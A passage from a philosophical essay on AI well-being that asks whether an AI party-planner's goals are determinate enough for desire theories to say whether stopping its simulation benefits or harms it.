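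We may be able to rule out some of these goals by experiment. If the planner learns that somebody is about to add a false record and keeps inviting guests, it probably isn't trying to get the record. But there may be no fact about the planner, including what it would do in other situations, that makes one of the remaining goals the right one. In that case, more observation would not help, as with the reward functions that fit the same behaviour. If the developers then stop the simulation on 13 February, there is no fact about whether the planner got what it wanted. We can't use a desire theory to tell whether it benefited, because there is no desire with a definite content to apply the theory to.

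A defender of AI well-being could reply that a goal need only be partly determinate. If the party takes place and the planner records it, the planner got what it wanted, whichever of the three goals it had. If the simulation stops at the start, the planner didn't get what it wanted under any of them. Human desires are not fully determinate either, and nobody concludes that people never get what they want. Chalmers similarly suggests that a model whose answers to a question vary with the wording may be in a state like the one the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing".

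We may be able to assess an agent's overall welfare even when it is indeterminate whether some of its desires are fulfilled. Suppose an agent has ten equally strong desires, and we count 1 for each fulfilled desire and −1 for each unfulfilled one. If seven are clearly fulfilled, one is clearly unfulfilled and two are indeterminate, the total is between 4 and 8, so the agent is doing well on any interpretation. If four are fulfilled, three are unfulfilled and three are indeterminate, the total is between −2 and 4, and there may be no fact about whether the agent is doing well or badly.

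This reply seems right, but only when the possible goals have some outcomes in common. The two interpretations of Karl, as wanting an apple or a pear, had none. Even for the party planner, the reply helps only in the first and last rows of the table. It doesn't help developers who wonder on 13 February whether stopping the simulation would be bad for the planner, because the answer then depends on which of the possible goals the planner has.
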